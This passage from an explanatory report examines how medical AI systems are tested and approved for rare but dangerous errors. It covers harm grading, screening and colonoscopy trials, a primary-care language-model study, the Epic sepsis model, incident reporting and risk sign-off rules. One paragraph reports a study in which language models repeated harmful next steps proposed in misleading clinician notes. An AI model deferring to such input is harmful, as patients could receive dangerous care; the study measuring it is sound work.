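The more serious the finding, the less often the AI missed it. But there were only 19 critical cases, so the true miss rate for those could be as high as 15%. The two studies are compatible, because an AI can miss serious findings less often than trivial ones and still miss them more often than radiologists do. Schalekamp and colleagues did not compare the AI's misses with radiologists'.

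They graded severity mainly by the type of finding, which is a rough guide to the danger for a particular patient. For example, the four "urgent" misses included both a mass near the root of the lung that a CT scan confirmed and a small lymph node that earlier scans had shown to be stable.

### How reliable are the grades?

Wu and colleagues report that physicians' ratings agreed for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options in NOHARM, but they count ratings as agreeing if they fall within two points of each other. Three physicians who rate an option 7, 8 and 9 therefore agree, although they consider its omission a mild, a moderate and a severe error. In 84% of cases the ratings were identical or one physician differed by a single point, but a single point can separate moderate harm from severe. The physicians' agreement on how serious an error would be is therefore less clear than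 their agreement on what to do.

Wu and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.784 for agreement between physicians, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It measures agreement on whether a piece of advice contained a given action, not on how harmful it was. The corresponding kappa in the dual-track benchmark, from cancer cases, is only 0.45.

Requiring all three physicians to agree that an error is "severe" guards against one alarmist rater, but it also lowers the count of severe errors. If each physician independently recognised 80% of severe errors, all three would agree on only 51% of them.

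Grading errors by harm also requires deciding how many mild errors are as bad as a severe one. NOHARM gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of models, not because patients or doctors consider severe harm 24 times as bad as mild harm. If the same weights are applied to the three grades in the Danish study, the AI's misses are 44% worse than the radiologists'. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, they are only 19% worse. The AI does worse in that study under any weights that rise with severity, so the choice of weights affects only the size of the difference.

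Even perfectly accurate grades would describe only potential harm. How likely an error is to hurt someone depends on who receives the advice. A doctor may already plan to order a blood test that an AI system omits, or may refuse to prescribe a dangerous drug that it recommends. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against treating their figures as rates of harm in real practice. *No-Harm-Jury* proposes replacing physician graders with panels of language models, which would make grading cheaper but would not show what happens to patients.

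### Are the difficult cases the dangerous ones?

A few studies record both difficulty and harm. Radiologists who review one another's work often use a scoring system called RADPEER, in which a score of 2 means an understandable miss and a score of 3 means a finding that the reader should have caught, as *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* explains. A letter then indicates whether the miss was likely to matter clinically. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* applied this system to 1,250 CT scans that trainees had read before a consultant did:

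| | Unlikely to matter | Likely to matter | Share likely to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable miss | 76 | 34 | 31% |
| Should have been caught | 24 | 41 | 63% |

Errors on the easier findings were twice as likely to be important as errors on the harder ones. A test made only of findings that are understandably hard to see would have left out 41 of the 75 important errors. Hindsight may exaggerate the pattern, because a reviewer who knows that a miss was serious may be less willing to excuse it. The readers were trainees, and AI may make different mistakes.

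Language models also seem to recognise some of the most dangerous mistakes more easily than milder ones. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models 61 difficult journal cases along with misleading notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis. Physicians had graded how much harm each of the clinician's proposed next steps could cause. On average, the models repeated 58% of the mildly harmful steps, 55% of the moderately harmful ones, 41% of the severely harmful ones and 32% of the potentially fatal ones.

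These percentages appear to count any step that a model repeated at least once in 20 attempts. Only 5% of the potentially fatal steps appeared in more than half of a model's attempts. There were probably only about 27 such steps, judging from the published percentages, so the exact rates are uncertain. However, 14 of the 21 model configurations repeated fewer steps at each higher level of harm.

Wind and colleagues found evidence of the opposite in their test of radiology questions. Without outside help, more than half of the models chose a high-risk answer on each of the 15 worst questions. Those questions made up 7.5% of the test but accounted for at least a third of all high-risk errors, so some cases are both difficult for most models and dangerous to get wrong. NOHARM could provide a broader test, because specialists rated both the complexity and the potential risk of its cases. However,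 Wu and colleagues don't report how closely the two ratings correlate.

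## Trials and monitoring of AI in clinical use

Trials and monitoring follow real patients instead of testing the software on written cases or stored images, so they can measure what happens after the software gives its advice. But dangerous errors are rare, and even a trial of 100,000 people may record only a few of a particular kind.

### Breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, software first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more.

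Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. False alarms were almost equal (772 and 765), and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening missed fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Readers missed some of these on the mammogram, while others appeared later. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. For example, *Subtype-specific screen-detected and interval breast cancer rates in population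 screening*, a study from Queensland, found that triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, made up a larger share of interval cancers than of screen-detected ones.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the ratio of the two rates as 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This just meets the researchers' goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it does not establish that AI lowers the rate. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the confidence interval for the absolute difference as 70 fewer to 28 more interval cancers per 100,000 women with AI.

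Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so most of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have come to light within two years without it. Some might have become dangerous later and others might never have done so, but all of them raise the sensitivity figure. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive of the cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, usually the slowest-growing (100 with AI against 67 without).

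The trial was too small to judge the rarer aggressive types separately. This table combines the screening results with interval cancer figures from Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*. The types differ in which receptors the tumour cells carry (ER is the oestrogen receptor), and the interval figures in the last row are what remains after subtracting the other types from the published totals:

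| Type of invasive cancer | Found at screening, AI v standard | Interval cancers, AI v standard |
|---|---|---|
| Luminal B | 65 v 58 | 23 v 30 |
| Triple-negative | 16 v 6 | 12 v 16 |
| HER2-positive, ER-positive | 13 v 6 | 5 v 7 |
| HER2-positive, ER-negative | 4 v 7 | 3 v 6 |

There were fewer interval cancers of all four types with AI, which is encouraging. But for triple-negative cancers, the counts were 12 with AI and 16 without, which is compatible with AI cutting the rate by almost two-thirds or raising it by more than half. The numbers in the last row are too small to support any conclusion.

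Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, was the only major type that radiologists found less often with AI (31 cases, against 40 without it), though the difference could easily be due to chance. A Spanish study also found fewer lobular cancers with AI, again with small numbers, while a retrospective study found no sign that the software scores them lower. The 600 cancers found at screening included one angiosarcoma, a rare cancer of the blood vessels. It was in the standard group, so the trial provides no evidence on how AI handles angiosarcoma.

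A larger trial could settle some of this. England launched one in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If half of the women have standard screening and develop interval cancers at the Swedish rate, they would have about 106 triple-negative interval cancers, enough to measure AI's effect on this type to within about 30%. They would have only about 40 that are HER2-positive and ER-negative.

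MASAI also tested radiologists working with AI, not AI alone. The software put 1.2% of examinations in its highest risk category, and radiologists called back only 39% of the women in that category. The trial's low rate of false alarms therefore depended on radiologists overruling the software.

### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, the most common kind of precancerous polyp. Advanced adenomas, which are large (at least 10 mm) or have worrying features under the microscope, are less common than other adenomas and more likely to become cancer.

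Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, summarise 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients, along with a computer model of what happens over the following ten years. The last column of this table estimates how many patients a trial would need in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, if the differences are real:

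| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% | 600 |
| At least one advanced lesion | 11.5% | 12.7% | 11,600 |
| Bowel cancer within ten years (modelled) | 0.82% | 0.71% | 98,000 |

A few hospitals can run the first trial in a year or two. The third trial would need almost 200,000 people and a decade of follow-up, and nobody has run it. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 studies and found no data on deaths or on cancers that appear between colonoscopies.

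The evidence on advanced lesions is mixed. In the pooled trials, AI raised the share of patients found to have at least one advanced lesion by a relative 16% (95% interval, 2% to 32%), not far below the 21% increase for adenomas in general. But the average number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed (0.13 against 0.12). *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy* cites an analysis of 48 trials in which no product significantly improved detection of advanced adenomas.

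Individual trials can't resolve this. MIMS's *AI fails to improve colonoscopic detection of advanced neoplasias* (2023) describes a trial of 3,213 people that found no improvement, but by the estimate above it had about a seventh of the patients it needed. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese hospitals. Doctors found 0.26 advanced adenomas per patient with AI and 0.24 without, which is compatible with anything from a 17% decrease to a 33% increase. AI probably helps a little with advanced lesions. The gain may be small because doctors already find most large polyps without it.

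The adenoma detection rate can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it counts a patient with one 3 mm adenoma the same as a patient with a 20 mm one. In the Taiwanese trial, AI added 0.21 adenomas per patient, and about three-quarters of the gain was in adenomas of 5 mm or less. These can still grow, so removing them may prevent some cancers, but removing a small adenoma is much less likely to prevent a cancer than removing a large one.

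Doctors care about the detection rate because a higher rate predicts fewer cancers. Hsu and colleagues cite evidence that each additional percentage point goes with a 3% lower risk of cancer between colonoscopies. On that basis, the eight extra points from AI would cut the risk by about 22%. But that relationship comes from comparing different doctors. A doctor with a high rate probably inspects the bowel more thoroughly and so also finds more dangerous lesions. Software can raise the same doctor's rate by pointing out tiny polyps, without improving the rest of the examination. The modelled reduction in cancer relies on the same relationship, so it isn't independent evidence that AI prevents cancer. The 95% interval for the modelled effect runs from 35 fewer cancers per 10,000 patients to 17 more.

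The costs are easier to predict. The same model estimates that 635 more patients in every 10,000 would need follow-up colonoscopies over ten years.

Guideline panels have looked at largely the same evidence and reached different conclusions:

- The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation for AI in screening and surveillance, by 13 votes to 6. Bretthauer and colleagues explain that the majority put more weight on possibly avoiding cancer than on the burden of extra procedures.
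- The international panel that had assembled the evidence for the European society made a weak recommendation against routine use.
- The AGA, an American society of digestive disease specialists, made no recommendation for or against.
- England's health technology assessor allows hospitals to use six products for four years while the companies collect more evidence, under NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026).

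The panels disagree mainly about how to act on an uncertain benefit. None of them claims that trials have shown fewer cancers.

NICE restricts AI to research for people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer. Many trials excluded these patients, whose bowels may look different or contain different kinds of polyp. The large average benefit in ordinary patients therefore left open whether AI helps this smaller group, who have much more to lose from a missed polyp. A later trial in Lynch syndrome found adenomas in 34% of patients with AI and 31% without, according to AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*. The difference was not significant, but the researchers warned that this does not prove the two methods are equivalent.

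### Language model assistants

Language models have a much shorter record in clinics, and much of the trial evidence, including the RaDaR trial, uses written cases. The best-known study of real visits is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. It compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. The tool ran on GPT-4o, checked the clinician's notes during the visit and interrupted only when it detected a possible error.

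Independent physicians then reviewed the notes from 5,666 of the visits and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is good evidence that the tool prevented common mistakes, but the reviewers worked from notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make the care look better than it was. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they felt no better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, which was not a significant difference.

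The study was too small to measure rare severe errors. If about half of the reviewed visits were in the AI group and reviewers found no severe errors of a given kind among them, the true rate could still be as high as one in 950 visits, by the rule of three. At a clinic with 100 patients a day, that would be about one error every ten days. To show that AI had halved the rate of a severe error from two per 1,000 visits to one, reviewers would have to read the notes of about 23,500 visits in each group.

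Korom and colleagues also found no case in Penda's patient safety reports in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. If every such case had led to a report, the roughly 20,000 visits in the AI group would put the rate of such harm below about one in 6,700. But some cases may have gone unreported. For example, if the clinician and the tool both mistook a patient's meningitis for flu, the patient might have gone to another hospital, and Penda might not have learned of the mistake.

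### The Epic sepsis model

In an older example, hospitals widely adopted a sepsis model before outsiders had tested it. The model, supplied by the software company Epic, warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold the study used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

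An alert could have made the most difference for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. The model identified 183 of these patients, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. Many of its other correct alerts were for patients doctors were already treating.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. A later Michigan study (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) examined when the original version made its predictions. The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but fell to about the level of guessing when the researchers left out those made after doctors had recognised the illness. The model seems to have learned partly from what doctors did once they suspected sepsis, much as the chest X-ray model had learned to recognise chest drains, so it would do worst on patients whose doctors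 had not yet suspected it.

### Incident reports and undiscovered misses

Once a product is on sale, regulators rely heavily on incident reports. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. A few products accounted for nearly all the reports, and most devices had none. The paper concludes that the reporting system is inadequate for assessing the safety of AI devices.

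A device with no reported problems may be safe, but it may also be rarely used, or its errors may have gone unnoticed. The FDA warns that its database cannot be used to calculate how often a problem occurs, because many incidents go unreported and nobody records how many times each device was used. Ten reports could come from 1,000 scans or from 10 million.

Missed diagnoses are especially unlikely to be reported. Users notice when software freezes, but when it clears a scan with a subtle tumour, the result looks the same as it would for a healthy scan. The miss is reported only if a doctor later finds the disease, goes back to the old scan, realises that the software had read it and decides that this counts as an incident. A device with 95% sensitivity is expected to miss 5% of cases, so even a doctor who notices the miss may not think the device has malfunctioned.

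In a hypothetical example, software reads a million scans, 100 of which show a rare disease, and misses the disease in 30 of those 100. Doctors later diagnose 20 of the 30 patients, recheck the original scans of eight, and report one miss to the regulator. That is one report from a million scans, although the software misses 30% of cases of the disease.

The number of misses found also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of mammograms from women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers, identified 18 cancers diagnosed after a negative screen. Eight were found as lumps that could be felt, and one on a chest scan done for another purpose. The other nine were found on MRI scans that the women had only because they were at high risk. Without those scans, the study would have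 counted only nine misses, at least at first, and the screening would have looked better. The AI tool had marked the right place in only three of the 18 cases.

The Swedish trial could count interval cancers because a regional registry records cancer diagnoses wherever a woman goes for care. Hospitals can do something similar for other diseases by linking AI results to later diagnoses, as Lin and colleagues did when they looked for emergency patients whom another department had recently sent home. Alternatively, hospitals can thoroughly re-examine a random sample of the patients whom the software cleared. This works for common diseases, but even a large random sample would contain hardly any missed cases of a rare one.

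### Agreement with earlier tests

Clinical use has mostly confirmed earlier findings about common outcomes. Retrospective studies had suggested that AI could find breast cancers that radiologists overlook, and in MASAI it helped radiologists find them. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, in which adenoma detection rose much as it had in trials. An exception is *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial in which the adenoma detection rate was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

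Evidence on the dangerous outcomes is weaker. HMP Global Learning Network reports on an analysis of more than 3 million colonoscopy records that found fewer cancers between examinations after AI came into use. But the analysis compared 2015–2019 with 2022–2025, and much else changed between those periods. Its adenoma detection rates were 1.8% and 3.6%, less than a tenth of those in trials, so the records must have left out most adenomas and may have left out many cancers too.

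Thresholds have repeatedly been a problem when AI systems move to new data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past examinations from England's health service, where it was more sensitive than the first human reader (54.1% against 43.7%). The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, but the data had shifted and they had to recalibrate the threshold. The hip fracture model had the same problem when it moved from Adelaide to Stanford. Both sensitivities in the English study are far below those in MASAI, probably in part because it followed women for 39 months, which gave missed cancers longer to appear.

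Upgrades can also improve performance only on the cases that were already being caught. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the highest risk score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers that did so went from 45.0% to 44.5%. Some interval cancers are invisible at screening, so no software could flag them all. But a hospital that tested the upgrade only on cancers its radiologists had found would have wrongly expected an improvement on interval cancers too.

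## What safety sign-off requires and how evidence on rare cases enters it

Trials and monitoring take years to show how a system performs on rare diseases, and many never show it. Someone still has to decide whether hospitals can use the system. Medical device companies normally base that decision on ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management.

### The risk calculation

ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company starts by listing hazards, which for diagnostic software include missed diseases and false alarms. It estimates how likely each hazard is to harm a patient and how severe the harm would be, then compares the risk with limits it has set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company has to reduce it, preferably by changing the design, otherwise by adding a safeguard, and only as a last resort by warning users. It then weighs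 the remaining risk against the benefit to patients. The standard doesn't set limits for acceptable risk, so each company has to set and justify its own.

For a missed disease, the estimate comes down to one multiplication:

patients harmed per year = patients with the disease × chance that the system misses it × chance that a miss causes harm

This formula doesn't include how difficult a case is. If the system recognises a disease, that disease adds little to the risk, even if most doctors struggle to diagnose it. The risk can rise a lot if the system misses a disease that every doctor recognises.

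Difficulty can still affect both chances. A system more often misses a disease that is difficult for it, and the doctors who check its output are less likely to catch the miss if the disease is also difficult for them. In the earlier comparison with five language models, physicians found only 30% to 38% of the diagnoses that a model had missed, compared with 51% overall. A company that assumed doctors would catch 51% of misses would have 27% to 43% more uncaught misses than it expected.

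Rarity lowers the first number in the formula. If one patient a year has a disease, a system that always misses it can harm at most one patient a year, so the hazard may look minor beside a slight weakness in detecting heart attacks. That is a reasonable way to compare total harm, but it doesn't measure the danger to the patient who has the disease.

When a company can't estimate the probability of harm, for example because its test included nobody with a given disease, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and judge the hazard on those. For a deadly disease, this is much stricter than assuming that the system does as well on it as on everything else.

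### What the US, English and EU rules ask for

In the United States, the most detailed text is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, which refers companies to ISO 14971. It is still a draft, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

The FDA warns in the draft that poor performance in a subgroup may limit the uses a company can claim for its device. The draft's general examples of subgroups are mostly demographic or technical, but in its detailed recommendations the FDA asks companies to describe the severity and subtypes of disease in their test data and to include "disease variables" in subgroup analyses. A study needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result on a subgroup only if the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise,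 "reasonable numbers" are enough, a term the draft doesn't define.

Many systems reject poor-quality images before analysing them, and the FDA notes that these may be the difficult cases. A device with a stricter filter can look more accurate because it skips them. The FDA suggests recalculating the results as if the device had got every rejected case wrong. If a device rejects 100 of 1,000 images and is right about 95% of the rest, its accuracy on this assumption falls to 85.5%. The FDA also recommends that companies test any comparator, such as a clinician, on the same patients as the device, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison. If the training data included only a few patients with a rare presentation, it suggests saying so on the label.

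The draft doesn't specify which rare diseases a company should test, how many cases to include or what miss rate is acceptable. It is also non-binding, and some software never reaches the FDA because programs that support a clinician's decision without analysing images can fall outside the definition of a medical device. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the FDA revised its policy on these programs in January 2026 and stopped considering how urgent the decision is and how readily users defer to automation. Both factors affect the chance that somebody catches an error in time.

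The FDA has so far published only a discussion paper on generative AI, in August 2026. In it, the agency proposes sorting functions by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be. Lenz compares these two axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971. The match is partial because independence affects whether anyone catches an error, but not how often the software makes one. The FDA also asks how to weigh advice to seek too little care against advice to seek too much, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much scrutiny each combination of independence and consequences would need.

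In England, a standard called DCB0129 requires a company that makes health software to appoint a named clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in risk management who is responsible for safety. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the company also keeps a hazard log, which tracks each hazard from discovery to monitoring, and writes a safety case report. A second standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital to do its own risk assessment. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells hospitals not to adopt technology that doesn't meet the standards.

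The current versions of the standards date from 2018. They set out a process for health software in general and have no rules on subgroups or on what a test set should contain. A safety officer could list a missed spinal abscess as a hazard but would find nothing in them on how many abscess cases the company should have tested the software on. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the standards don't adequately address the risks of AI. For now, health bodies need only "have regard to" them, but later versions are likely to be binding. A consultation on revising them closed on September 11, 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

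In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation defines risk in the same way as ISO 14971 and requires the remaining risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, with appropriate statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. It sets no minimum number of rare-disease cases, and a representative test set may contain hardly any.

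These data requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules by a year, to August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. MedTech Europe, an industry body, had recommended the delay, according to its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026). The requirements could change again before then, because a December 2025 proposal would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

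### One hazard from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads the triage notes of patients with back pain and tells hospital staff who needs to see a doctor the same day. (The numbers in this example are invented.) One hazard is that the software clears a patient with a spinal abscess, who goes home and dies or becomes paralysed.

The company tests the software on 40 patients with confirmed abscesses, and the software misses two. The estimated miss rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 16.9%. The hospitals that will use the software see a million patients with back pain a year, 400 of whom have an abscess. The company estimates that only one miss in five ends in death or paralysis, because staff catch some misses and some patients come back in time.

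| | Lower limit (0.6%) | Best estimate (5%) | Upper limit (16.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed abscesses a year | 2 | 20 | 68 |
| Deaths or paralysis a year | 0.5 | 4 | 14 |

Before the test, the company decided to accept no more than six deaths or cases of paralysis a year from a single hazard. The best estimate is within this limit, but the upper end of the estimated range is far above it. The FDA's draft guidance says that conclusions based on the best estimate alone are generally not acceptable in a study's main analysis, so the company treats the risk as too high.

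It could test more patients, but it would need more than 400 abscesses to bring the upper limit for the miss rate down to 7.5%, which corresponds to six patients harmed a year, even if the software kept missing 5% of them. That is more abscesses than all the hospitals see in a year.

Instead, the company adds a safeguard. Any patient with a fever, weak legs or a history of injecting drugs sees a doctor, whatever the software advises. If this catches three-quarters of the abscesses the software misses, the expected harm falls to one patient a year, with an upper bound of about three. The company would stay within its limit if the safeguard caught at least 56% of the misses.

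It is hard to know whether the safeguard would catch that many, because the software missed only two patients in the company's test. Old records could show how many people with abscesses had one of the three signs. But the software probably misses the patients with the fewest signs, so the safeguard would work less well for them than for abscess patients in general. The safeguard would also send another 50,000 patients without an abscess to a doctor each year. Whoever signs off has to decide whether the software's benefits, such as shorter waits for everyone else, justify the extra work for doctors and the remaining risk.

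Suppose the company had looked only at average accuracy and required at least 95%. The software gives the wrong advice to about 2% of patients without an abscess.

| | Average accuracy | Deaths or paralysis a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software misses 5% of abscesses | 98.0% | 4 | Approve |
| Software misses every abscess | 98.0% | 80 | Approve |
| Software misses 5%, with the safeguard | 93.0% | 1 | Reject |

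Abscesses are too rare to affect the average, but the safeguard's extra false alarms lower it by five points. The company would therefore approve software that missed every abscess and reject the safest of the three versions.

### Signing off with few rare cases

One response to missing evidence is to narrow the intended use. NICE did this for people with Lynch syndrome, restricting AI for colonoscopy to research. These patients meanwhile lose any benefit the software offers. Narrowing the use works only for conditions already diagnosed. A hospital can't exclude patients with undiagnosed abscesses, for example, because it doesn't know who they are.

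Companies can also enrich the test set with rare cases, but this takes time and money and may still include few or none of the cases that matter. The enriched test in the Adelaide hip study had only six X-rays of the abnormal bones that seemed to cause trouble. Inventing cases takes much less of both, and Ramaswamy and colleagues added four emergencies to their triage test during peer review. But invented patients have the symptoms their author thought of, which real patients may not have. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to explain how they generated any synthetic data and why the data suit the purpose, but it doesn't say when such data can replace data from real patients.

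Deferring to a clinician leaves fewer decisions to the software. In the Swedish breast screening trial, a radiologist still read every examination, which limited the reduction in readings to 44%. But the software's score determined which women got a second reader. If the software missed a woman's rare cancer and gave her examination a low score, she got less human attention than she would have had without AI. Deferral based on the software's confidence has the same problem and is also subject to the limit on selective accuracy described earlier.

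Hospitals can release software in stages, starting with a period when it runs silently and staff compare its output with what happens to patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists this among the kinds of evidence the FDA is considering, along with review by clinicians and prospective studies. Google's mammography system went through such a stage in England, which revealed the threshold problem described earlier. During that stage, the 12 sites did extra work and their patients got no benefit from the software. A silent period is good at revealing common problems like this one. For the back pain software, though, the first 10,000 patients would include about four abscesses. Even if the true miss rate were 16.9%, there would be a 48% chance that the software missed none of the four.

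The last option is to approve the software and monitor it, with a rule for when to stop using it. NICE's four-year approval of six colonoscopy products is similar, but it has an end date instead of a stopping rule based on harm. Monitoring is useful because earlier tests can't answer every question. The FDA has said that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing real-world conditions, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*.

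How well a stopping rule works depends on how many errors people notice. Suppose hospitals learn of one in ten missed abscesses and agree to withdraw the back pain software, which has no safeguard, if they hear of five misses in a year. If the true miss rate is 5%, they would expect two reports a year, and the chance of withdrawing the software needlessly is about 5%. If the miss rate is 16.9%, the chance that they would withdraw it within a year is about 81%, but by the fifth report it would probably have missed about 50 patients, ten of whom would have died or become paralysed. If hospitals learn of only one in 50 misses, the chance of withdrawal at that higher miss rate falls to about 1%.

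The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about generative AI before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this approach for other devices but has been reluctant to use it. The agency generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that it clears as equivalent to existing ones.

### How much proof to demand

Requiring proof on every rare condition would keep almost any broad system off the market. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes at least about 300 confirmed cases per disease. Covering 5,000 rare diseases would therefore take about 1.5 million cases, and some diseases don't have 300 known patients. Licensing exams don't require such proof from doctors, who often miss spinal abscesses or diagnose them late.

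Delay also harms people. Suppose triage nurses without software would miss 15% of the abscesses in the worked example, and the software would miss 5%. Each year spent collecting more evidence would then lead to 40 more missed abscesses and eight more patients dead or paralysed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, described the agency's looser policy on decision-support software as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026).

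People who want more evidence on rare conditions reply that relying on averages exposes patients with those conditions to a risk that nobody has measured. For example, software might prevent 100 missed heart attacks a year but cause 20 more missed abscesses. Total harm could fall, but patients with abscesses would be worse off. A defender of averages can answer that nobody knows in advance which disease they will get, so everyone's chances improve. That argument is reasonable for abscesses but weak for people who already know they have a rare inherited condition.

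The comparison with doctors is also less favourable to AI than it looks. Doctors differ from one another, and a second doctor often catches what the first one missed. Software sold to 500 hospitals can make the same mistake in all of them, though a single update may correct it everywhere. Hospitals and regulators also have much less experience of how AI handles unfamiliar cases than of how trained doctors handle them.

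Rare cases are still needed under a lower standard, such as "at least as good as clinicians". Suppose that nurses triage the same 40 patients with abscesses and miss six, while the software misses two. At best for the software, the nurses missed the same two patients and four others. Even then, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the two were equally good. The company would have reason to think its software was better than the nurses, but it couldn't be confident, and the 40 additional missed abscesses a year in the argument about delay would be just as uncertain.

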